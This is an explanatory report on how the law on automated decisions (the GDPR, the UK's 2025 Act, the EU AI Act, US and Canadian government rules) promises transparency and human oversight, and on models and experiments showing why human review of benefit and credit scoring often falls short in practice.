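# Transparency and human oversight of AI systems in government and finance: why formal commitments diverge from operational practice

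## Terms, actors and the written duties

Public authorities and financial firms use software to make, or help make, decisions about individual people, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, whether an applicant gets a loan, or whose file an investigator opens first. Lawmakers in Europe and North America have promised that the person will learn why the decision went as it did, and that a human being will be able to correct it if it is wrong. The first promise is usually called transparency. The second is human oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people monitor a system, check its outputs and can correct or stop it. How often either promise is kept in practice depends partly on the people and the software, and partly on the wording of the rules, which determines whom they bind, when they take effect and which systems they cover.

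### One benefit claim and one loan application

Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country buys software from a company to score incoming claims for likely error. EU law calls the company the provider (the organisation that builds or sells a system) and the agency the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The provider knows how the model works and how it performed in testing. The agency knows the claimants and the benefit rules, but it may never see the test results unless the contract obliges the provider to hand them over.

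An automated decision is a decision about a person produced by software, with no human judgement that could change it. For example, an agency makes an automated decision when its software scores a woman's claim and a high score stops her payment without anyone looking at the file. If a caseworker sees the score and then makes the formal decision, the software is only decision support. The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who checks the output in an individual case. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the software's recommendation.

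The reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful only if he has the authority, competence, information and time to change the result. Even then, he may accept the output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Or he may follow the score mainly when it agrees with what he already believed about the claimant, which researchers call selective adherence. The agency can test whether he is checking by mixing a few outputs it knows to be wrong, called seeded errors, into his caseload and counting how many he catches.

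The agency then writes to the claimant. If the letter gives reasons for the decision about her, it contains an individual explanation. She can ask the agency to reconsider the decision and then appeal to a tribunal, which will want to know what part the score played. By then several months may have passed, and the caseworker may not remember the file.

For a loan application, the bank often builds its own scoring model, which makes it both provider and deployer, or it buys a score from a credit bureau. Before the model goes live, the bank has it tested by staff who did not build it. This testing is part of model risk management, a bank's process for validating, monitoring and controlling the models it relies on, which financial supervisors have inspected for years. The applicant applies on her phone. The software approves or refuses clear cases within seconds and sends borderline ones to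 an underwriter, who is the reviewer here. A refused applicant can complain to the bank, then to an ombudsman or a data-protection authority, and finally to a court. Unlike the benefit claimant, she can also apply elsewhere.

Transparency, in both stories, covers three different documents. A public register is a published list of the algorithmic systems an organisation uses, with some facts about each. A journalist can learn from it that the agency scores claims, but the claimant can't learn why her payment stopped. An individual explanation gives her the reason, such as an old income figure, but not how often the software gets incomes wrong. That error rate belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider writes for reviewers and auditors and neither the journalist nor the claimant normally sees. An organisation can produce one of these documents well and neglect the other two,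 and a rule that requires "transparency" without naming the reader lets it choose which one to produce.

### The GDPR and its British successor

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In both stories, the controller is the deployer. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. A bank would normally rely on contract or consent, and it must then let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the result. A benefits agency would normally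 rely on a statute, which must itself supply the safeguards.

Article 15 requires the controller to tell a person, on request, whether it makes decisions about her that fall under Article 22. If it does, it must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. It has one month to answer, or three in complicated cases. Courts have had to decide how much information is enough and when a credit score itself counts as the decision.

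The data-protection authority can fine a controller that breaches either article up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The affected person can also complain to the authority or sue for compensation. But each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, so the benefits agency may be exempt from a fine that the bank could receive for the same breach.

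The text of Article 22 does little to stop an organisation from evading it by adding a token human. Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a controller cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, builds on these guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, which asks whether the reviewer may alter the outcome, has the training to dispute it, is free of pressure not to, and has the information, tools and time. Its example on time is about as close as any of this guidance comes to a number an inspector could check. A reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, at 100 pages each, has to read 21 pages a minute.

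Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the package would move Article 22 away from its present form, a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments in the Council also seem to have disliked the idea. Their presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and in March EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the redesign of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the Council's draft. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the Council seemed likely to deliver less reform than the Commission wanted, and the European Parliament had yet to take its turn. White & Case's law firm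 alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, written after 27 July 2026, described the GDPR amendments as still under negotiation, and on that account the existing Article 22 still applied to the bank and the agency at the end of the summer.

Section 80 of Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, and notes that it is not retroactive. An organisation may now take significant decisions by software alone, provided it tells people about those decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The stricter rules still apply mainly to sensitive data, such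 as health or ethnicity, for which the organisation needs either explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis backed by a substantial public interest.

The British Act also makes law what the European guidelines only advise. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from her data. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers may declare by regulation that a given kind of review does or does not qualify. They may also specify how and when an organisation must provide the safeguards, since the Act sets no deadline for a human to respond. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, which can fine organisations up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of people's data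 rights, opened a consultation on updated guidance.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

Data-protection law starts from the decision made about a person, whereas the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems as products. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits and scoring creditworthiness, so both example systems may count as high-risk.

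Articles 13 and 14 bind the provider. Article 13 requires it to design the system so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and the means of oversight. This is technical transparency, written for the agency rather than the claimant. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret or disregard the output, and stop the system. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto complain that the article assumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities and does not properly account for research on rubber-stamping. Their complaint has some force, because a provider can supply a stop button and a warning about automation bias but cannot control how many files the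 agency assigns to each caseworker.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, to keep its logs for at least six months, and to inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them. The list does not explicitly include time for oversight, which the Spanish authority treats as a separate condition. Article 27 requires public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring systems to assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the oversight measures and the route for complaints.

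Article 86 gives the claimant a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human makes the decision.

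All this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that lawmakers fast-tracked, entered into force and moved the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The regulation cites late technical standards and late national authorities as the reasons. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86. Article 27 now lets a deployer cross-refer to the data-protection impact assessment it has already done, and the regulation requires the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to draw up a questionnaire.

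The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27. Article 86 is elsewhere in the Act, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. It is unclear whether a claimant could use it today, because the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts older systems from Article 86 as well.

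Under the same clause, a bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design stays outside the high-risk regime indefinitely. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model, even if other firms put them into use later. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A claimant whose agency bought its software in 2026 could therefore wait four years before the duties that lawmakers agreed in 2024 apply to that software.

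Most of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for providers and deployers that breach them, with lower caps for smaller companies. These fines cover Article 26 but not Articles 27 and 86, for which each member state must set its own penalties. Each state also decides how far to fine its public authorities. A deployer that ignores a request for an explanation may therefore face different consequences in different countries. The 2026 regulation closes this gap only for systems that the AI Office supervises, where infringement of any applicable provision can now bring a fine. A benefits agency that buys its software from someone else is supervised by national authorities instead.

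### North American instructions to government

The US and Canadian rules are instructions from the centre of government to its own departments. They bind federal benefits offices and loan programmes but not private banks.

The American one is memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment that an uninvolved colleague reviews, monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and take feedback from users and the public. People affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

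Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices. An agency whose high-impact system falls short must safely stop using it, which on paper is a harsher sanction than a fine. However, the agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and, as far as law and policy allow, publish a summary. Small pilots are also exempt if they meet certain conditions. According to a footnote, the memorandum creates no rights for the public. If an agency skips the human review, the claimant can't go to court on the basis of M-25-21, so the checking stays within the executive branch.

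Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades systems by the impact of the decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) quotes the directive's 2021 text. For decisions with a high or very high impact, it required specific points of human intervention during the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The government has since revised the directive, so this wording may not be current. The 2021 text required a human decision-maker in these cases, whereas under the GDPR, having a human make the decision takes a case out of the rule on automated decisions.

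### Scope clauses

A scope clause defines which systems a duty applies to. It applies before the rest of the rule, because an organisation outside the scope can ignore everything else. The main scope clauses differ in the criteria they use and in who first decides whether a system is covered.

| Rule | Test | Who applies it first | Effect of adding a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision "based solely on automated processing" | The controller | Genuine review takes the decision outside the article |
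| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "No meaningful human involvement" | The controller, subject to any ministerial regulations | The same, with the word "meaningful" in the statute |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision | The agency | None by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Annex III use, unless the system poses no significant risk of harm | The provider | None by itself |

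"Solely" is the narrowest test. A benefits agency that has been stopping payments automatically might start sending each stopped claim to a caseworker, who clicks "confirm". If the click counts as human involvement, the claimant loses the protection of Article 22, including the right to demand human intervention, although nothing about her case has changed. Under the European guidelines, the click doesn't count. But the agency is the first to judge whether its own process complies, and the claimant who might challenge that judgement receives a letter with an official's name on it, which suggests that a person made the decision.

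LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office with the law firm Shoosmiths, identifies two roles for human review in British law. Review determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a compliance task in its own right. This gives organisations an incentive to claim that a human reviews their decisions, because the claim lets them avoid the Article 22 safeguards for solely automated decisions and they have to defend it only if somebody asks. LOTI notes that decisions outside Article 22 are often still subject to human review and transparency duties under wider data-protection law or public-sector rules.

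Within the British Act, a few words change what counts as an automated decision. For ordinary organisations, the test is whether there was meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, the same section treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that wording, a decision would not count as entirely automated even if the officer who had the opportunity never used it.

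The American test is meant to close this loophole. M-25-21 provides that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the caseworker's click does not by itself change a use's status. But the phrase "principal basis" opens another loophole. A footnote accepts that AI may be part of a decision process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. An agency can argue that its caseworkers weigh the score along with much else, so human judgment may still help take a use out of scope as one of the "other factors". Benefits and federal loans are on the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses, and an official who wants to rebut the presumption must notify the chief AI officer in writing. But the introduction to that list also refers to AI "that serves as a principal basis", so the presumption seems to assume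 the point in dispute.

The AI Act classifies software by its task. A harmless Annex III system can leave the high-risk class if it meets any one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), which the law firm Paul, Weiss listed in its 2026 summary of the Commission's draft guidelines: it performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of finished human work; it detects patterns or deviations in decisions without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or it does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, so most credit-scoring and fraud-scoring systems should remain high-risk, regardless of who signs the decision letter. A tool that only reads income figures from scanned payslips might well be exempt as preparatory, even though a misread figure can cause a claim to fail just as a bad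 score can. Under the draft guidelines, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting an AI agent into parts that look harmless, because the exemption has to fit the combined system.

The provider makes this assessment itself, although it has an obvious interest in the outcome. It must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration. Lawmakers kept it but deleted two of the required entries, including the short summary of why the provider considers its system not high-risk. The public will be able to see that a provider has claimed an exemption and under which condition, but not its reasoning. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

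Whether these clauses apply also depends on the definition of the technology. M-25-21 excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote, so a benefits formula in ordinary code, with no machine learning, falls outside the memorandum however many payments it stops. Article 22 of the GDPR covers such a formula, because any automated processing of personal data qualifies.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

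Green, then at the University of Michigan, studied this kind of wording in 41 documents from many countries that mandate or advise human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the principle each relies on.

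Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The GDPR is one of them and the model for many of the others. Twelve of the twenty give people a right to human intervention after the decision. Fourteen documents stress human discretion, meaning that the official must remain free to depart from the algorithm. This group includes Canada's directive and all ten documents on the American tools, in which vendors, agencies and courts defend a contested score on the ground that nobody has to follow it. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh other relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

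According to Green, all 41 policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, an assumption their drafters rarely examined. He argues that most of the research suggests otherwise, and that the policies cause harm of their own by making doubtful systems look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame for errors from the vendor and the agency to the caseworker. His objection to the "solely" rules does not depend on this research. Public bodies already have a human make the final decision in most high-stakes cases, so these rules miss many of the cases that cause public outcry, and nominal human involvement is enough to satisfy their wording. A right to intervention afterwards also requires the injured person to find out that she has the right and to exercise it.

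Green found his documents by searching for recent laws, academic articles and news reports, so the counts of 20, 14 and 7 describe his collection rather than legislation worldwide. The group on discretion would shrink to four without the American tools, which he picked because they were controversial. The survey also predates the final AI Act, M-25-21 and the new British articles. These limits do not affect the argument about the shared assumption, which depends on the evidence of what reviewers do in practice.

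He proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to proceed only after public review and approval. The newer rules go part of the way, since Article 27 of the AI Act and the American impact assessment require written work before deployment. Article 27 requires the deployer to describe its oversight measures, and M-25-21 requires the agency to ensure that its measures are suitable. Neither requires evidence that reviewers, given their job and caseload, would catch the system's mistakes.

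## Theoretical models of human review

A caseworker with full power to overrule the software may still leave the agency's decisions no better than before, or make them worse. Simple counting shows how this can happen with yes/no decisions, without any assumption about the caseworker's diligence.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose the software recommends either paying or stopping each claim, and every recommendation is either right or wrong. Call the share of wrong recommendations e. The reviewer corrects some share of those, h, but he also overturns some share of the right ones, f. His corrections remove errors in e·h of all cases and his mistakes add errors in (1−e)·f, so review reduces errors only if

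e·h > (1−e)·f

If software makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones fixes 200 errors and leaves 300. If he also overturns 3 per cent of the 9,500 right ones, he adds 285 errors, for a total of 585, compared with 500 from the software alone. To break even, he would have to keep f, the share of right recommendations he overturns, down to about 2.1 per cent (200 divided by 9,500).

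Overturning even 3 per cent of right recommendations matters because there are 19 of them for every wrong one. The reviewer only helps if he is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, he has to be more than 99 times as likely, and a reviewer who still catches 40 per cent of errors breaks even when f, the share of right recommendations he overturns, is 0.4 per cent.

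In the example the reviewer overrides 485 recommendations, or 4.85 per cent. A manager who saw that figure might take it as a sign that he is thinking for himself, and perhaps he is. But three very different reviewers could produce it:

| Wrong outputs corrected (h) | Right outputs overturned (f) | Override rate | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0% | 4.85% | 15 |
| 40% | 3% | 4.85% | 585 |
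| 0% | 5.1% | 4.85% | 985 |

An override rate alone therefore does not measure the quality of review. The manager also needs to know what share of the overrides were right. Review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides were right, but in the worked example only 41 per cent were.

This count treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. Suppose each of the 200 corrections restored a payment to someone entitled to it, and each of the 285 new errors paid someone who wasn't. An agency that regards a wrongful stop as twice as bad as a wrongful payment would then call the review a success, even though it raised the total number of errors to 585. The formula is also correct only if overturning a wrong answer produces a right one. That is true when the only choices are to pay or to stop payment, but a reviewer who spots a wrong benefit amount can replace it with another wrong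 amount.

A further complication is that h and f tend to move together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which reviewers gather cues that something is wrong until they have enough evidence to step in. If managers tell reviewers to override more readily, the reviewers will act on weaker evidence, so they will catch more errors (raising h) but also overturn more correct outputs (raising f). To raise h without raising f, they need better evidence or more skill in reading it.

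### Time, effort and blame

With 240 cases in a 480-minute day, the caseworker has two minutes for each, assuming no breaks or interruptions. If a proper check, in which he opens the payslips and compares the dates, takes ten minutes, he can check 48 files, a fifth of the total, and has to let the rest through unchecked. If he picks those files at random and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them, h is 16 per cent, however conscientious he is. He could let the software pick the files where its confidence is lowest, but then nobody would look at the errors it makes with high confidence.

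Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put workshop participants in roughly this position, giving them 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Even with enough time, a reviewer has to want to check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models him as choosing between accepting the software's answer and working out the case himself, which costs him effort. Write p for the software's chance of being right, r for his own, c for the cost of the effort and v for what a right answer is worth to him. He accepts the software's answer if

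p > r − c/v

Suppose the reviewer would be right 90 per cent of the time and the software is right 85 per cent of the time. If the effort of deciding for himself offsets a tenth of the value he places on a right answer, he compares 80 for his own judgement with 85 for the software's and accepts the software's answer. He knows that he is the better judge, but the small gain in accuracy doesn't justify the effort. The paper proposes a bonus for deciding independently, although an agency that tried this would need some way to tell whether reviewers had worked independently or only appeared to.

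Accurate software makes this problem worse. In the model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a worker can submit the AI's output unchanged without any effort, but is more likely to catch an error if he works harder. The paper builds on a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025), who showed that under certain payment schemes the cost of keeping people attentive can grow rapidly as the AI improves. For example, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors finds one in every 50 files when 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, but one in every 250 when 1 per cent are. If each check takes effort that he values at £2, the reward for each error found would have to rise from £100 to £500 to keep him checking. Caseworkers earn salaries rather than a payment per error, so the model doesn't describe their pay. But any other reward they might get for finding an error, such as thanks from a manager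 or a sense of being useful, also becomes five times less frequent.

Blame can also affect a reviewer's decisions. He is responsible if he wrongly overrides a recommendation, but can blame the software if he wrongly accepts one. If he would be blamed equally for either mistake, he should override as soon as he thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If he would be blamed four times as much for a mistaken override, he should wait until he is 80 per cent sure the output is wrong, and will therefore accept outputs he thinks are 75 per cent likely to be wrong. A scandal about wrongly stopped payments might reverse the ratio, and he would then overturn any stop he thought was more than 20 per cent likely to be wrong.

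Ordinary office rules can unintentionally produce the same imbalance. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they couldn't justify changing it. Gaube and colleagues worry about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a design principle that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career under such a target. This seems right, but removing deterrents to overriding raises f as well as h, which would be a mistake in the worked example. If extra paperwork halved both, total errors would fall from 585 to about 540, because most of that reviewer's overrides were wrong.

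### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation reduces the reviewer's skill, which the models discussed so far treat as fixed. She wrote mainly about process plants, but also about flight decks, where engineers had automated routine control and kept a human operator to watch for trouble.

In Bainbridge's argument, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left to monitor the automated system and do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. But people lose physical skills they don't use, and they retrieve knowledge less efficiently if they seldom need it. They also build up such knowledge by using it and seeing the results, which a classroom course can't replace. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so he needs to be more skilled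 than average, despite having had less practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Citing earlier vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called it an impossible task to monitor a computer that the plant installed because human judgement wasn't good enough, since it is unclear on what basis a human should judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

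Some of these arguments apply better than others to a benefits office. The half-hour limit and the need for fast reactions matter less, because a caseworker who is unsure about a claim can put it aside until the afternoon. The argument about knowledge applies well, because a caseworker who has spent five years confirming scores has had little practice in working out entitlement from the documents, and a recruit who joined after the software arrived may never have had any. The objection about judging the computer's decisions is weaker here, because the caseworker can phone the claimant and learn something that was never in the data.

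She recommended regular practice, by hand or on a simulator, and training in general strategies for unfamiliar faults. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. An agency that buys software to save staff time is unlikely to have budgeted for this training. She also rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, arguing that they would stop trusting it. Anyone who plans to test reviewers with seeded errors has to address that objection.

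### Elish and Wagner on responsibility without control

One reason organisations may keep the reviewer, even if review works this poorly, is that he is useful when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares him to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure over which he had limited control, and here he protects the reputation of the technology.

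Her two main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. At Three Mile Island, the operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to monitor, and managers had tolerated the filter problem that set off the accident for weeks, but newspapers blamed human error. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the automatic protections switched off. Two junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring an autopilot then had to recover from a stall by hand. Airbus already knew of the icing fault and had begun to replace the sensors, but news reports focused on the pilots.

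Elish notes that when American regulators certify an autopilot, they count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover the handover, so if that goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A rule that treats a caseworker's signature as the safeguard would work in much the same way. Elish limits her argument to public blame, mostly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, where investigators had traced the overdoses to the manufacturer's software by the time the press took an interest. The two famous accidents she relies on can't show how often the pattern occurs.

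*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) examines routine cases, in which nothing has crashed and the human simply approves. Wagner calls this quasi-automation, meaning that a person serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated system. One of his cases is police searches of air passengers flagged by an algorithm. An EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Based on conversations with people who know the field, Wagner thinks an officer is highly unlikely to ignore a flag, partly because the police use the searches to test the algorithm. The officer is still personally liable for the search.

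Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Four cover the familiar conditions of time, competence, information and authority. Two others are whether operators get enough support and whether they have to adapt to the system. The last is heavy personal liability, a warning sign because it suggests that the organisation wants someone to blame. Wagner also expects operators to use their authority regularly, not just hold it formally, and considers their agency probably insufficient if they very rarely disagree with the machine.

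Wagner's final test, how often the reviewer disagrees with the system, can't show whether review is working unless somebody knows the system's error rate. If only one output in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error and overturns no correct output disagrees in 0.5 per cent of cases, which looks like rubber-stamping. Rare disagreement is still a good reason to investigate. Wagner's other criteria are easier to apply, because an inspector can find out how many seconds a guard has for each decision without knowing whether the decisions were right.

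### Meyer and Rowan on formal structure

Many organisations set up review procedures long before anyone expects a scandal, so blame doesn't fully explain them. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives a more general explanation. It argues that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards those structures as rational and proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources and helps the organisation survive. But the structures may not suit the work, so the organisation decouples them from what its staff actually do. It also reduces internal control, because close inspection would threaten the legitimacy it has gained.

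Under this theory, we would expect the benefits agency to adopt an oversight policy, a named overseer and a training module without changing its daily target of 240 cases. This can happen without anyone lying, because the policy team reports to the regulator, the operations team is responsible for the backlog, and the two teams have little reason to share information.

The same gap could arise because the agency is short of money or doesn't know how to measure review. One way to test this explanation is to see whether the agency starts counting missed errors once it has the money and a method. An agency that lacked only these would start, but one that valued the procedure for its appearance would have a reason not to.

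### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, approached the matter from the other end and asked what a reviewer would need in order to succeed. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if he meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** he can change the system or its effects. A button that sends a warning to an inbox nobody reads gives him only a "pseudo-option".
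- **Epistemic access:** he knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** he can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** he wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests suitable weight.

The usual legal list of authority, competence, information and time covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well and self-control in part, but it has no real equivalent of fitting intentions. The effort and blame models concern those intentions. A caseworker with authority, training, a full file and enough time may still agree with the software because agreeing is safer for him. Sterz and colleagues add that role conflicts can undermine intentions, as when a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates also has to check the ranking for unfairness.

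On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. This gives a test that Elish's cases lack. An agency can't fairly hold reviewers responsible for an error if it denied them the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent it. People seem to sense this. In the drone-crash study in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

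The weak point in the definitions of both power and knowledge is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, and defend the vagueness on the grounds that a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements. That is reasonable in a definition, but the word is too vague for an inspector to use as grounds for failing an agency.

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a research seminar, turns the conditions into something closer to a procedure. Monitoring depends on whether the relevant cues are available and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention depends on whether the overseer is able to act and whether the action is feasible at that moment. These distinctions help locate a failure. If the file never shows that an income figure is two years old, more training won't help, but if the date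 is there in small print, a clearer screen layout might.

The framework also divides oversight into several layers. Caseworkers handle single outputs as they arrive, developers look at patterns across many cases, and compliance staff enforce the rules. The arithmetic counts only the case that an override changes, so it misses any later errors the override helps prevent. For example, if caseworkers report that the software keeps misreading one kind of payslip and the developers fix it, 200 corrections may prevent thousands of later errors. But caseworkers will keep correcting the same fault if nobody collects their reports.

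Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. Finding that risk on paper is useful, but an employer still wouldn't know how many bad rankings either overseer would catch.

### Predictions and measurements

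The models predict the direction of these effects but not their size. Cutting the time per case should lower h, more accurate software should weaken the motive to check, and punishing overrides should lower both h and f. Sometimes the effects work against each other. A new reviewer may know the benefit rules poorly but distrust the software, while an experienced reviewer may know the rules but have stopped checking. Researchers need experiments to measure how strong automation bias is, and records from working systems to measure how often reviewers override the software.

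An agency that logs only overrides knows the override rate, e·h + (1−e)·f, but can't recover e, h and f from it. To estimate them separately, it needs a second team to decide some cases again without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. These must include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, because those contain the missed errors. In the worked example, 300 of the 9,515 accepted recommendations are wrong, so a team that re-decided 200 accepted cases would expect to find about six errors, which is too few to estimate h reliably. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the agency knows in advance how many there are.

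Even the second team may not know whether a loan decision was right. If the bank refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid, so the team can establish only that it would have decided differently.

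## Experiments on people who review algorithmic recommendations

Testing whether reviewers catch errors requires cases with known outcomes. Ben Green, who later surveyed the 41 oversight policies, and his Harvard colleague Yiling Chen used American court records on 47,141 felony defendants whom judges had released before trial. The records showed which defendants later missed a court date or were arrested again. Green and Chen trained a model to predict those outcomes from five facts about each defendant, such as age and number of prior arrests. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, the model scored the first as riskier about 67 per cent of the time, making it about as accurate as the tools American courts use.

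### Judging a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. Each participant estimated the risk that 25 defendants would break the terms of release, in steps of 10 per cent. One group saw only a short profile of each defendant, and the other also saw the model's estimate. Every answer earned a score of

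1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if he didn't. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer of 50 per cent always scores 0.75.

People without the model averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the model alone averaged 0.807. So the model helped, but participants would have done better by copying it.

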